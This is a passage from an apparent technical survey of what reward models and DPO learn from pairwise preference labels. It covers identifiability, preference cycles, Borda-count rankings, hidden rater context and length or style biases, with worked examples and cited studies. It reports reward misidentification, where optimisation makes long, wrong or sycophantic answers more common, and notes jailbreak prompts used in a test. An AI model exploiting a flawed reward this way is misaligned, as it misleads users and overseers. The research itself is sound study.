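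In the snack experiment and another on image similarity, Si found that differences between people were enough to explain the shares well. These results show that researchers could mistake disagreement between people for difficulty in the comparisons, but they don't show that the comparisons were equally easy.

### Close answers and overlooked differences

Difficulty matters for language models because raters may overlook what is most important. A fluent medical answer with a subtle error may get half the votes against a correct one, even though nearly every rater would reject it after checking. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. The model is

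$$\log \frac{P(a \text{ over } b)}{P(b \text{ over } a)} = \eta + \beta\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in utility that raters would see after considering everything relevant, $\beta$ is how much attention that difference receives, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring the answer shown first. Three quite different situations all give *a* 62 per cent of the votes:

| Situation | $\Delta$ | $\beta$ | $\eta$ |
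|---|---|---|---|
| *a* is slightly better and raters notice | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| *a* is much better but raters mostly miss it | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| *a* is worse but has an appealing format | −1 | 1 | 1.5 |

Xing proves that passive labels, collected without measuring or influencing attention, can't separate utilities, attention and $\eta$. For any utilities and any levels of attention, some choice of $\eta$ on each pair fits the data perfectly. If there are no defaults, the majority on each pair prefers the better answer, but any utilities that respect those majorities fit equally well with suitable levels of attention. In both cases, collecting more labels or training a larger reward model doesn't help.

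In the proof, attention and the default can both differ for every pair, so there are two free parameters for each observed share. Real defaults may be more regular. For instance, a developer who shows the answers in random order can estimate the effect of position. The effect of hidden errors is harder to estimate, because the developer would have to know which pairs contain them.

Repeated labels don't solve the problem either, because they reveal only the sum $\eta + \beta\Delta$. If every rater overlooks the error in the medical answer, repeated labels make the population look as if it were guessing. If raters could abstain, many might sincerely report no preference. The quantities that Saravanan and colleagues identify therefore describe how raters respond to the answers as they see them, which may differ from how they would respond after checking.

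Uneven attention can also make a Bradley-Terry model rank options wrongly, even when most raters choose the better option in every pair. In Xing's example, *a* is better than *b* and *b* is better than *c*. If about 60 per cent of raters choose *a* over *b*, 60 per cent choose *a* over *c* and 88 per cent choose *b* over *c*, the fitted model ranks *b* first. This happens because *b*'s large win over *c*, where the difference was easy to see, outweighs its narrow loss to *a*.

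Xing looked for such inconsistencies in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Excluding ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 32 models. Circular patterns, which no single set of scores can represent, accounted for 4.2 per cent of the variation in the log odds. Chance alone would produce about 2.5 per cent on average and would reach 4.2 per cent less than one time in a hundred. The inconsistency was small, and it weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side. It also doesn't show that attention was the cause, because the votes combine many people and prompts, and differences in taste can produce circular patterns too.

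Measurements other than the choice, such as response time, may help distinguish answers that are close in quality from answers whose differences a rater overlooked. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true differences were known. A single choice contained almost no information about the size of the difference (0.0001 bits), while the response time contained 0.035 bits. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But these differences were visible to anyone who looked. A rater who never notices the error in a medical answer may choose quickly, which would make the comparison look easy.

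## What a scalar reward model learns from holistic labels

A standard reward model gives each response a single score, whether raters split because they guessed, because they fall into opposed camps or because some overlooked errors. If all raters share the same weights and the same logistic noise, the score is their overall utility, measured in units of the noise, plus a constant for each prompt. If their weights differ, the score may not match any rater's utility. It is then a compromise that depends on the training objective and on which pairs the raters compare.

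### The closest scalar fit

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the labels and don't assume that any true scores exist. For a given prompt, unlimited labels determine a preference probability $p(a,b)$ for every pair that raters compare, which is the share of labels that favour *a*. Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training chooses the scores $r$ that minimise

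$$\sum_{\{a,b\}} q(a,b)\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(p(a,b)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big)\Big).$$

Here $q(a,b)$ is the fraction of all comparisons that are between $a$ and $b$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the predicted probability equals the actual one and grows as the difference between them increases. Training therefore fits the actual probabilities as closely as one score per response allows, giving more weight to pairs that raters compare more often.

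The match is exact if there is a positive number $h$ for each response such that the odds of *a* over *b* are always $h(a)/h(b)$. The scores are then $r = \log h$. For three responses, this means that the odds around the loop must multiply to 1:

$$\frac{p(a,b)}{p(b,a)}\cdot\frac{p(b,c)}{p(c,b)}\cdot\frac{p(c,a)}{p(a,c)} = 1.$$

Raters with identical weights and logistic noise meet this condition. A mixture of groups generally doesn't, even if each group does.

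An exact fit doesn't mean that raters share a utility function, though. Pukdee and colleagues show that the fit is also exact whenever the winning and losing responses come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong language model for the winners and a weak one for the losers. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the first source to its probability under the second. If the strong model gives the friendly answer about rice 30 per cent of the time and the weak model 10 per cent, that answer's score is $\log 3$, or 1.10, even though no rater was involved.

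When preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, collecting more labels doesn't correct the predicted probabilities. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues built two sets of preference probabilities with the same best-fitting scores, only one of which followed the model. With 131,072 labels, the learned scores were close to the best-fitting ones in both cases. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the set that didn't follow the model, compared with 2.8 points for the set that did.

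### A cycle of preferences

The clearest failure is a cycle. Suppose three answers have these criterion utilities:

| Answer | Accuracy | Warmth | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| *b* | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A third of the raters care only about accuracy and rank the answers *a*, *b*, *c*. A third care only about warmth and rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The rest care only about safety and rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. Each rater is consistent, but two-thirds prefer *a* to *b*, two-thirds prefer *b* to *c*, and two-thirds prefer *c* to *a*. The odds are 2 to 1 for each of these preferences, so their product around the loop is 8.

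If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the best-fitting scores must be equal. Renaming *a* as *b*, *b* as *c* and *c* as *a* leaves the data unchanged, so the data give no reason to score one higher than another. The model then predicts 50 per cent for every pair and is wrong by 17 percentage points on each. With only 100 labels on each pair, a test of fit gives a chi-square of 34 on 1 degree of freedom, which is overwhelming evidence against the model.

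The test works only if raters compare every pair in the loop. If they never compare *c* with *a*, the scores $2\log 2$, $\log 2$ and 0 fit the other two pairs perfectly, and the model predicts that 80 per cent would prefer *a* to *c*, when in fact 33 per cent do. If raters see only two answers per prompt, there are no loops to check.

This kind of misfit is a different problem from non-identification. If two equal groups have opposite rankings, every pair splits evenly, so the best scores are again equal, but this time they fit the data perfectly. The scalar model hides a disagreement in both populations, but only in the cycle does it fit badly enough to be rejected. Even then, rejecting it doesn't identify the criteria, because the shares in the cycle would be the same if the three groups cared about humour, brevity and tone.

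A model with more than one number per response can represent the cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) discusses the General Preference Model, which gives each response a vector and computes a preference from two vectors so that swapping them reverses its sign. With two numbers per response, the three answers could be arrows of equal length, 120 degrees apart, with the log odds of each pair proportional to the sine of the angle between them. Arrows of the right length fit the cycle exactly. But rotating all three by the same angle changes no prediction, so their coordinates can't be read as accuracy or warmth.

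*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that scores can agree with every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. It also proves that a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows, assuming that every possible ranking of the responses has a positive probability. In the simplest case, all rankings are equally likely. But real raters mostly agree that a sensible answer beats gibberish, and the Chatbot Arena votes in the previous section contained only slight traces of cycles. Scores that match every majority can still get the proportions wrong, as a single Bradley-Terry model did for the snacks.

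Replacing human raters with a language model may not solve the problem. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports that one model's repeated choices may come from several coherent rankings, which produce cycles when pooled. A mixture of Bradley-Terry models can recover the separate rankings.

### The Borda count

In less symmetrical cases, training has to rank some answer first, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows which one. The paper defines "hidden context" as anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which criterion she has in mind. It assumes that labels are unlimited, that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the model can give any response any score. Under these assumptions, the scores rank responses by their Borda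 count, which is the average probability that a response beats another one.

The proof is short. At the best fit, no change to a single score can improve the result, which requires

$$\sum_c \sigma\big(r(a) - r(c)\big) = \sum_c p(a,c)$$

for every response *a*, if a comparison of *a* with itself counts as a tie. The model therefore gets each response's average win rate right, even where it gets the individual pairs wrong. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, the scores and the actual win rates have the same order. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace this equation back to Zermelo's work on tournaments.

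Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong. Answer *a* has a utility of 10 for 60 per cent of raters and 0 for the rest. Answer *b* has a utility of 3 for 90 per cent of raters and 1 for the other 10 per cent, all of whom dislike *a*. Answer *c* has a utility of 2 for everyone.

| Answer | Average utility | Wins against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6.0 | 60% against *b*, 60% against *c* | 60% |
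| *b* | 2.8 | 40% against *a*, 90% against *c* | 65% |
| *c* | 2.0 | 40% against *a*, 10% against *b* | 25% |

Answer *a* has by far the highest average utility, and a majority of raters prefers it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks *b* first because *b* beats *c* decisively. It predicts that 54 per cent of raters would choose *b* over *a*, but only 40 per cent do.

The result also depends on which answers are being compared. If the developer draws both answers in each pair independently from the same pool, each answer's win rate is averaged over that pool. In this example, *b* comes first if *c* makes up more than a quarter of the pool, and *a* comes first if *c* makes up less, even if no rater's opinion of *a* or *b* changes. A language model that produces many paraphrases of one weak answer can therefore change the order of two better ones.

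Some developers first reduce the labels on each pair to a majority verdict. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model then ranks responses by how many others they beat. This method, called the Copeland rule, puts *a* first. Reducing the labels this way changes how the model resolves disagreement, even if it is meant only to remove noise.

Real reward models can't give every response an arbitrary score, because they use the same parameters to score them all. As a result, a model can contradict even a unanimous preference. Suppose a highly simplified model's score is a constant times the number of words, and everyone prefers a 100-word answer to a 120-word one, and both to a 10-word one. Training makes the constant positive because the 10-word answer is so much shorter than the two preferred to it, and the model then scores 120 words above 100. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by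 Ge and colleagues showing that such failures can occur for any of a broad class of training objectives when the score is linear in fixed features. Large networks are far more flexible, though the theorem has since been extended to richer models. One possible remedy is to reweight the comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy found weights that restore unanimity and agreement with majorities.

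### Why average utility is out of reach

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always use comparisons with hidden context to rank answers by the raters' average utility. Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students.

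Suppose that mentioning the grants lowers utility by 1 unit for 80 per cent of raters and raises it by 10 units for the other 20 per cent. The average gain is $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$, so including them is better on average. If raters always choose what they prefer, 80 per cent of the labels favour leaving them out. Now suppose that the minority gains only 2 units. The average becomes −0.4 but the labels are the same, so an algorithm that gets one case right must get the other wrong.

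Noise in the choices reveals a little about strength of preference, but not enough to recover the average advantage. With logistic noise of size 1, the majority in the first case would still choose the answer with the grants 27 per cent of the time and the minority practically always, giving it a total share of 42 per cent. A Bradley-Terry model would score it 0.34 below its rival, although its true average advantage is 1.2, because the logistic curve flattens out. A rater who gains 5 units already picks the better answer 99.3 per cent of the time, so doubling the gain can hardly add any votes. The share would depend on the average difference alone only if choice probabilities rose linearly with utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* extends the impossibility to every continuous model of choice, if there are at least two types of rater and the labels are anonymous.

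These theorems allow any pattern of utilities. As the previous section explained, a developer who knows the criterion utilities and assumes normally distributed weights can estimate the average weights from pooled labels, and therefore the average utility. The impossibility applies to developers who lack such knowledge, as is usual with holistic labels.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also have a positive result. Write rater $i$'s utility as an average plus a personal deviation,

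$$t_i(a) = \bar t(a) + e_i(a).$$

If the deviations are independent across responses, have the same distribution, and satisfy a mild technical condition, the learned scores rank the responses by average utility. Normal and uniform deviations both satisfy the condition. The theorem suits momentary slips, which might affect any answer equally.

Differences in weights usually violate it. The deviation is then

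$$e_i(a) = \sum_k (w_{ik} - \bar w_k)\,u_k(a),$$

where $\bar w_k$ is the average weight on criterion $k$. It varies more for a very warm answer than for a neutral one if people disagree about warmth, and it moves together for two warm answers. Suppose everyone gives accuracy a weight of 1, while weights on warmth are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each comparison has normal noise of variance 1. Let *a* have accuracy 1 and warmth 2, *b* accuracy 0.8 and warmth 0, and *c* zero on both. The average utilities are 1, 0.8 and 0. Answer *a* beats *b* by 54 to 46 and *c* by 67 to 33, while *b* beats *c* by 79 to 21. With all pairs compared equally often, *b* wins 63 per cent on average and *a* only 60, so the reward model puts *b* first. People's disagreement about warmth has cost *a* its place, although on average they neither like nor dislike warmth.

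### Direct preference optimisation

Many developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, or DPO. It relies on a formula for the best policy under the usual penalty for straying from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Solving that formula for the reward gives, apart from a constant for each prompt,

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

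where $\pi$ is the policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry objective and trains the language model directly. The scalar is still there, only in a different form.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* accordingly finds that DPO raises the probability of responses in the order of their Borda counts. To examine how much the choice of rivals matters with more realistic preferences, the researchers took 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, estimated how much different groups of respondents valued each option, and calculated Borda counts for various ways of sampling the rivals. Moving away from uniform sampling could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136. In half of the cases, shifting less than 23 per cent of the sampling probability was enough. This shows that such reversals can occur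 without contrived numbers, although the result depends on the model that turned respondents' answers into utilities, since they never compared the options in pairs.

With better labels, a developer could train directly towards average utility. Pairs of labels from the same person help to measure disagreement and allow an approximate correction to the DPO objective. An exact method needs a label from every type of rater on every pair of responses. Suppose there are two types, whose utility differences between *a* and *b* are 3 and −1. Both choose *a* with probability $0.95 \times 0.27 = 0.256$, and both choose *b* with probability $0.05 \times 0.73 = 0.035$. The ratio is $e^{2}$, where 2 is the sum of the two differences. In general, when all types agree, the log odds that they chose *a* equal the sum of their utility differences, so the developer can recover the average by dividing by the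 number of types.

In this example, the types agree only 29 per cent of the time, and the method discards the other labels. The paper proves that direct training cannot avoid discarding these labels if there are more than three types and the loss depends on the responses only through the two policies. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average them.

The researchers tested the exact method on a Llama model with three types of simulated rater, which preferred long, short and medium-length texts respectively. Agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4 to 71.7 per cent for DPO, and from 89.6 to 93.9 per cent for a separate reward model. To get a unanimous label for each pair, they asked the simulated raters repeatedly until all three agreed. The improved methods therefore used more judgements than the ordinary ones, and real raters might not change their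 answers as readily.

### Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theory on labels from two known criteria. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset contains pairs of chatbot answers, some labelled for helpfulness and honesty and others for harmlessness. A reward model trained on both sets doesn't receive the criterion as an input. This initially made little difference because the prompts differed enough for the model to infer the criterion from them. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5 agreed with the original raters 63 per cent of the time when it used the same criterion as they did.

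They then trained models that estimate a mean and a variance for each answer, and calculated what share of the total variation in utility the means accounted for:

| Training labels | Explained variance |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 |
| Both combined | 0.53 |

One would expect the drop for the combined labels if the hidden criterion makes the same answer good under one label and bad under the other. A second type of model, which estimated a probability for each of ten utility levels, showed the same pattern with lower figures.

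The labels don't fix each prompt's origin, so these figures depend partly on the origins the network happens to assign, which affect how much the means vary across the dataset. The drop is still suggestive because all the models had the same architecture, but 0.53 doesn't mean that 47 per cent of the variation comes from the hidden criterion.

The researchers also tested ordinary reward models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful response higher in about half of the pairs, the one trained on harmlessness almost never, and the one trained on both in about a quarter. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at identifying helpful answers. When the researchers scored answers by the low end of their estimated score distributions instead of the mean, the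 best model's rate of favouring harmful responses fell to about 13 per cent, with little loss in helpfulness. They didn't train a chatbot with any of the reward models.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, reused the relabelled data to study a different question, so their results don't replicate the explained-variance figures. They gave their models the criterion behind each label. When the criterion always matched the type of prompt in training, accuracy on the opposite combinations was still below 55 per cent. This was because the training data contained no harmful requests judged for helpfulness.

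### When one number is enough

The obvious defence of scalar rewards is that a developer who releases one chatbot for everybody has to settle on one way of ranking answers. If only the aggregate matters, the developer may not need to know which criteria went into it. This is reasonable, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* supports a version of it, arguing that the right target for a single policy is the average reward, which is a scalar.

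Their argument starts from the fact that the zero point of each group's utilities is arbitrary. Suppose one group values *a* at 3 and *b* at 1, and an equally large group values them at 0 and 1. A developer who maximizes the utility of the worse-off group picks *b*. Adding 5 to both of the second group's utilities changes none of its choices, but now the same rule picks *a*. The average favours *a* either way. The researchers prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages rank the options the same way after such shifts.

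But the average is stable only if all groups' utilities are in the same unit. Multiplying the second group's original utilities and noise by 4 leaves its choices unchanged but gives *b* the higher average, 2.5 against 1.5. The paper avoids this by assuming that all groups have the same noise. Without that assumption, or some other way to compare strength of feeling between people, the objection to the worse-off rule also applies to the average.

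One can also defend the Borda count itself because it favours answers acceptable to many people and limits the influence of a few raters with extreme preferences, which Siththaranjan and colleagues concede could be an advantage. Its critics reply that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones. It also rewards insincere labels. A rater who likes *b* best and sees *a* as its main competitor can help *b* by marking *a* as worse than *c*, even if she prefers *a* to *c*.

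*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares how well different ways of aggregating preferences do in the worst case. It scales all utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes logistic choices with steepness $\beta$. It proves that if each rater gives one label, every method has some population for which the method achieves at most about $2/\beta$ of the best possible average utility, or a fifth when $\beta = 10$. Maximising a Bradley-Terry score can do about half as well as this limit for large $\beta$, and with the usual constraint on straying from a reference model, the worst case can become exponentially bad. Nash learning from human feedback, which uses the pairwise probabilities to find a policy that no other policy beats, reaches the limit. For the cycle of *a*, *b* and *c*, it would give each answer a third of the time. These are worst cases, and Gölz and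 colleagues don't claim that ordinary populations come close to them.

The defence therefore needs several premises. The developer must want the aggregate that training produces, or have reason to think that raters differ too little for the choice to matter. Raters may often differ that little, since personal weights hardly improved predictions in the tests by Eldagla and colleagues. The raters must also resemble the people who will use the chatbot, a condition that failed in the Pell Grants example. And the developer must accept the aggregate's trade-offs for every use. If the learned score is accuracy plus warmth, the curt and the friendly answers about rice both score 3. A hospital that wants accuracy to count three times as much needs scores of 9 for the curt answer and 5 for the friendly one, which can't be calculated from two equal scores. The learned score also can't be used to apply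 a rule that no amount of warmth may make up for an unsafe answer.

The last premise is that if a score ranks the compared answers well, it will also rank well the answers that the chatbot produces after training. This can fail if, for example, accurate answers in the training pairs were nearly always the longer ones.

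## Criteria that rise and fall together in the training pairs

If the accurate answers in the training pairs are always the longer ones, the developer can't tell from the labels which of the two qualities raters wanted. This problem remains even if all raters weigh the criteria the same way and the developer knows how good each response is on each criterion. Per-criterion labels wouldn't solve it, because they only help to establish how good the responses are.

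### The spanning condition

Let $w = (w_1, \dots, w_K)$ be the weights that all raters share, and let $d$ be the list of criterion differences between the two responses in a pair. The share of raters who pick the first response is $F(w \cdot d)$. With the noise fixed at size 1, unlimited labels reveal this share, and therefore $w \cdot d$, for every compared pair. Another list of weights $w'$ predicts the same labels exactly when

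$$(w - w') \cdot d = 0 \quad \text{for every compared pair.}$$

The weights are identifiable exactly when the differences $d$ span all $K$ dimensions, meaning that $K$ of them are linearly independent, as in the full-rank condition for questionnaires. Otherwise, some direction $v$ is perpendicular to every $d$, and adding any multiple of $v$ to the weights does not change the probability of any label. An equivalent test is whether the smallest eigenvalue of $M$, the average of $dd'$ over the compared pairs, is above zero. This works because $v'Mv$ is the average of $(v \cdot d)^2$, which is zero only when $v$ is perpendicular to every $d$.

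The condition is about differences within pairs. If the two answers to each prompt are always equally accurate, the labels contain no information about the weight on accuracy, even if accuracy varies a great deal from prompt to prompt.

The condition also relies on noise in the choices. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) gives a counterexample without noise. Suppose that no weight is negative and that the second option in every pair is better on every criterion. Raters then always pick the second option, whatever their weights, even if the differences span all dimensions. With logistic noise, the size of the majority would show how much better the second option is, and so provide information about the weights.

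### A long, wrong answer

Suppose that longer answers are always more accurate by the same proportion, and choose the units so that one extra unit of length comes with one extra unit of accuracy. Every training pair then has differences of the form $(s, s)$. Three lists of weights predict the same labels for such pairs but disagree about a long, wrong answer that is 2 units less accurate and 3 units longer than a short, correct one:

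| Weights on accuracy and length | Share for the better answer in a training pair with differences (2, 2) | Share for the long, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 88% | 12% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 88% | 62% |
| (0, 1) | 88% | 95% |

Any other weights that add up to 1 fit the training pairs equally well, including (2, −1), which would mean that raters dislike length.

Testing the model on new pairs from the same source doesn't help, because the criteria rise and fall together in those pairs too. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) uses the term "reward misidentification" for a learned reward that has a low test error but leads to poor behaviour once a system optimises it. One typical cause is that the reward relies on a nuisance variable that correlates with what people want.

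### Why optimisation makes the difference matter

A wrong score for an answer that no chatbot ever writes would do no harm. But optimisation makes high-scoring answers more common, including answers that were rare or absent in the training pairs. Under the usual penalty for straying from a reference model, the best policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

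Suppose the reference model gives the short, correct answer 99.9 per cent of the time and the long, wrong one 0.1 per cent of the time, and that $\beta = 0.3$. If the learned weights are (0, 1), the wrong answer scores 3 higher, so optimisation multiplies its odds by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, raising its probability to 96 per cent. With weights (0.5, 0.5) the probability rises only to 0.5 per cent, and with (1, 0) it falls to about one in a million. Only about two in 1,000 training pairs sampled from the reference model would contain the wrong answer, so the labels would provide little evidence about its score, which matters most.

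If the reference model never gave the wrong answer, the formula would keep that answer's probability at zero, and all three lists of weights would lead to the same policy. The penalty protects much less against answers that are merely rare, unless $\beta$ is large.

### Reward models that agree on test data

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models with similar accuracy also agree after optimisation. They pretrained a T5 language model five times with different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each version, giving 25 for each task and model size. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, were almost equally accurate on held-out data. Their average accuracy was 71.4 per cent for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2 per cent for helpful dialogue, with standard deviations below one percentage point.

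The models agreed much less about which answer was best. In best-of-*n* selection, a language model generates *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Two reward models with different pretraining picked different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time, for both tasks and at every size. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further.

Models with similar accuracy may still fit individual pairs differently, and some of their disagreement may be estimation error. But the effect of pretraining is what one would expect if the labels don't determine the weights in some directions. In a model with fixed features, the gradient for each training pair is a multiple of $d$, so plain gradient descent never moves the weights in a direction perpendicular to all the differences. In the example with accuracy and length, training from weights (0, 0) ends at (0.5,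 0.5), while training from (0.4, −0.4) ends at (0.9, 0.1). The labels determine only the sum of the weights, so how it is divided between accuracy and length depends on the starting point.

Averaging several reward models helps where their errors differ. In best-of-*n* selection on the summaries, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the unoptimised policy's answers 85.3 per cent of the time. The figure rose to 87.3 per cent for an average of five models with the same pretraining and 90 per cent for five with different pretraining. The judge was an even larger reward model trained on the same data, so it may have shared some of these models' errors.

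Averaging reward models can't correct an error that all of them make. After reinforcement learning, about half of the helpful answers were formatted as lists, compared with about 8 per cent of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, although the summaries raters preferred had been only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. In both cases, most or all of the five reward models favoured the change, and so did their average. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence that the labels support what the models agree on.

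A change of base model can have a larger effect than a change of random seed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same set of about 77,000 preference pairs, with the same settings. They had each model score single words as answers to a question about what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based model did, and ranked words about relationships lower. The underlying language models already differed in the same way before any preference training.

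This gap narrowed during the first third of training and then remained stable. In experiments with datasets of different sizes, removing most of the difference between the two base models took about 100,000 pairs, and that was not enough to close the gap between either of them and a third, Qwen. Since more data helped, the labels probably contain a little information about these values, so this looks like weak identification. The experiments can't confirm this explanation because they varied the source and number of labels but not how much the paired answers differed in these values. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related effect, that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by their own base model, whatever preference data they were trained on.

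### Nearly collinear criteria

Criteria are exactly collinear if, in every training pair, the difference between the two responses on one criterion is the same linear combination of their differences on the others. This is unlikely in practice. For example, even if longer answers are usually more correct, the data will eventually include a long, wrong answer. If the criteria are only nearly collinear, the weights are identifiable, but estimating them can take very many labels.

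Suppose the true weights are (0.5, 0.5) and a developer has 10,000 labels, 9,900 on pairs with differences (1, 1) and 100 on pairs with differences (1, −1). The first group estimates $w_1 + w_2$ with a standard error of about 0.02. Only the second group provides information about $w_1 - w_2$, and its standard error is 0.2. The model will therefore predict the share of raters who choose each answer very accurately for new pairs of the common kind. But for the share who would choose the long, wrong answer over the short, correct one, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 40 to 60 per cent, even if the estimate equals the true value.

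More generally, suppose the differences on two criteria average zero, vary equally and have correlation $\rho$. If most choices are close, estimating $w_1 - w_2$ as precisely as $w_1 + w_2$ takes

$$\frac{1+\rho}{1-\rho}$$

times as many labels. This is 19 times as many for a correlation of 0.9 and 199 times as many for 0.99. Ge and colleagues give a bound for any number of criteria, which applies to the Bradley-Terry model and some others. With probability $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated weights after $n$ labels is at most a constant times

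$$\sqrt{\frac{K + \log(1/\delta)}{\lambda\, n}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $M$. The bound becomes infinite as $\lambda$ approaches zero.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the effect of correlated criteria on UltraFeedback, a dataset with separate scores for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated preference labels from a reward that gave truthfulness a weight of ¼ and instruction following a weight of ¾, and chose training sets in which the two scores had different correlations. They then tested ordinary Bradley-Terry reward models, which received only the texts and the labels, on new examples with either the same correlation or a negative one:

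| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changes, while accuracy on the other examples falls by almost seven points. Correlation can't explain the whole gap between the columns, which is already 4.8 points when the training scores are uncorrelated. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a developer would face in practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the weights are identifiable in all these training sets and that the loss of accuracy is a statistical problem.

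The same paper states a stronger condition than spanning, called latent positivity, which requires every combination of the relevant qualities to have some chance of occurring. Learning a weighted sum doesn't require this, because pairs that differ only on accuracy and pairs that differ only on safety are enough to determine both weights. But if raters value accuracy only in safe answers, the developer also needs labels on answers that are accurate and unsafe.

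### Length and style in reward models

Length is the best-documented case. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites a study by Singhal and colleagues in which raters chose the longer response in 56 to 63 per cent of pairs across open preference datasets. In the reward models, this mild imbalance became a strong correlation between length and reward.

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B on a widely used preference dataset and tested it on RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect responses in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. The model picked the correct response 87.6 per cent of the time when that response had the more elaborate style, 70.6 per cent when the styles matched, and 42.4 per cent when the incorrect response was more elaborate. In mathematics, the last figure was 21.4 per cent. A model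 that ignored style would get similar results in all three conditions.

Correlations between length and reward are harder to interpret, because longer answers may be better. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found correlations between 0.27 and 0.37 in three recent reward models with 8 billion parameters. Adjusting the scores for length didn't remove the correlations on this test, and in one model the correlation rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

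Planting an irrelevant feature avoids this ambiguity. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) tested reward models on data with an added sycophantic phrase. A standard reward model's accuracy on examples from the same distribution was 11.4 percentage points lower than with training on clean data. The drop was 1.7 points for the paper's own model, which was designed to separate causal from spurious features. Such a design can help when some pairs break the correlation between the features. If none do, the labels fit both features equally well, and choosing between them requires an assumption about which one matters.

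This is why all of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's models for helpfulness and harmlessness failed on combinations of prompt and objective that were missing from the training data. When the data contained some of these combinations, a causally inspired model did better on them than an ordinary one.

### Reweighting and penalties

A developer who has the labels can give more weight to the pairs that go against a correlation between criteria. Wang and colleagues estimated how each training pair affected a model's errors on RM-Bench, reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4 to 56.6 per cent when style favoured the incorrect response and fell from 87.6 to 73.6 per cent when it favoured the correct one. Overall accuracy barely changed. The researchers had used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so it isn't an independent test, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by only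 1.4 points.

As a side effect of the change, accuracy on harmless requests that a chatbot should answer fell from 96.3 to 52.2 per cent when the full answer was more elaborate than the refusal. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop to a small group of training pairs in which raters had rejected a short refusal. In such pairs, length rises with willingness to answer, so correcting for length also weakened the preference for answering.

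Reweighting can't help with exact collinearity, because positive weights don't change which directions the differences span. About 5 per cent of the pairs in this experiment received negative weights, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs. Swapping does more than reweight, because it trains the model on the opposite of what raters chose.

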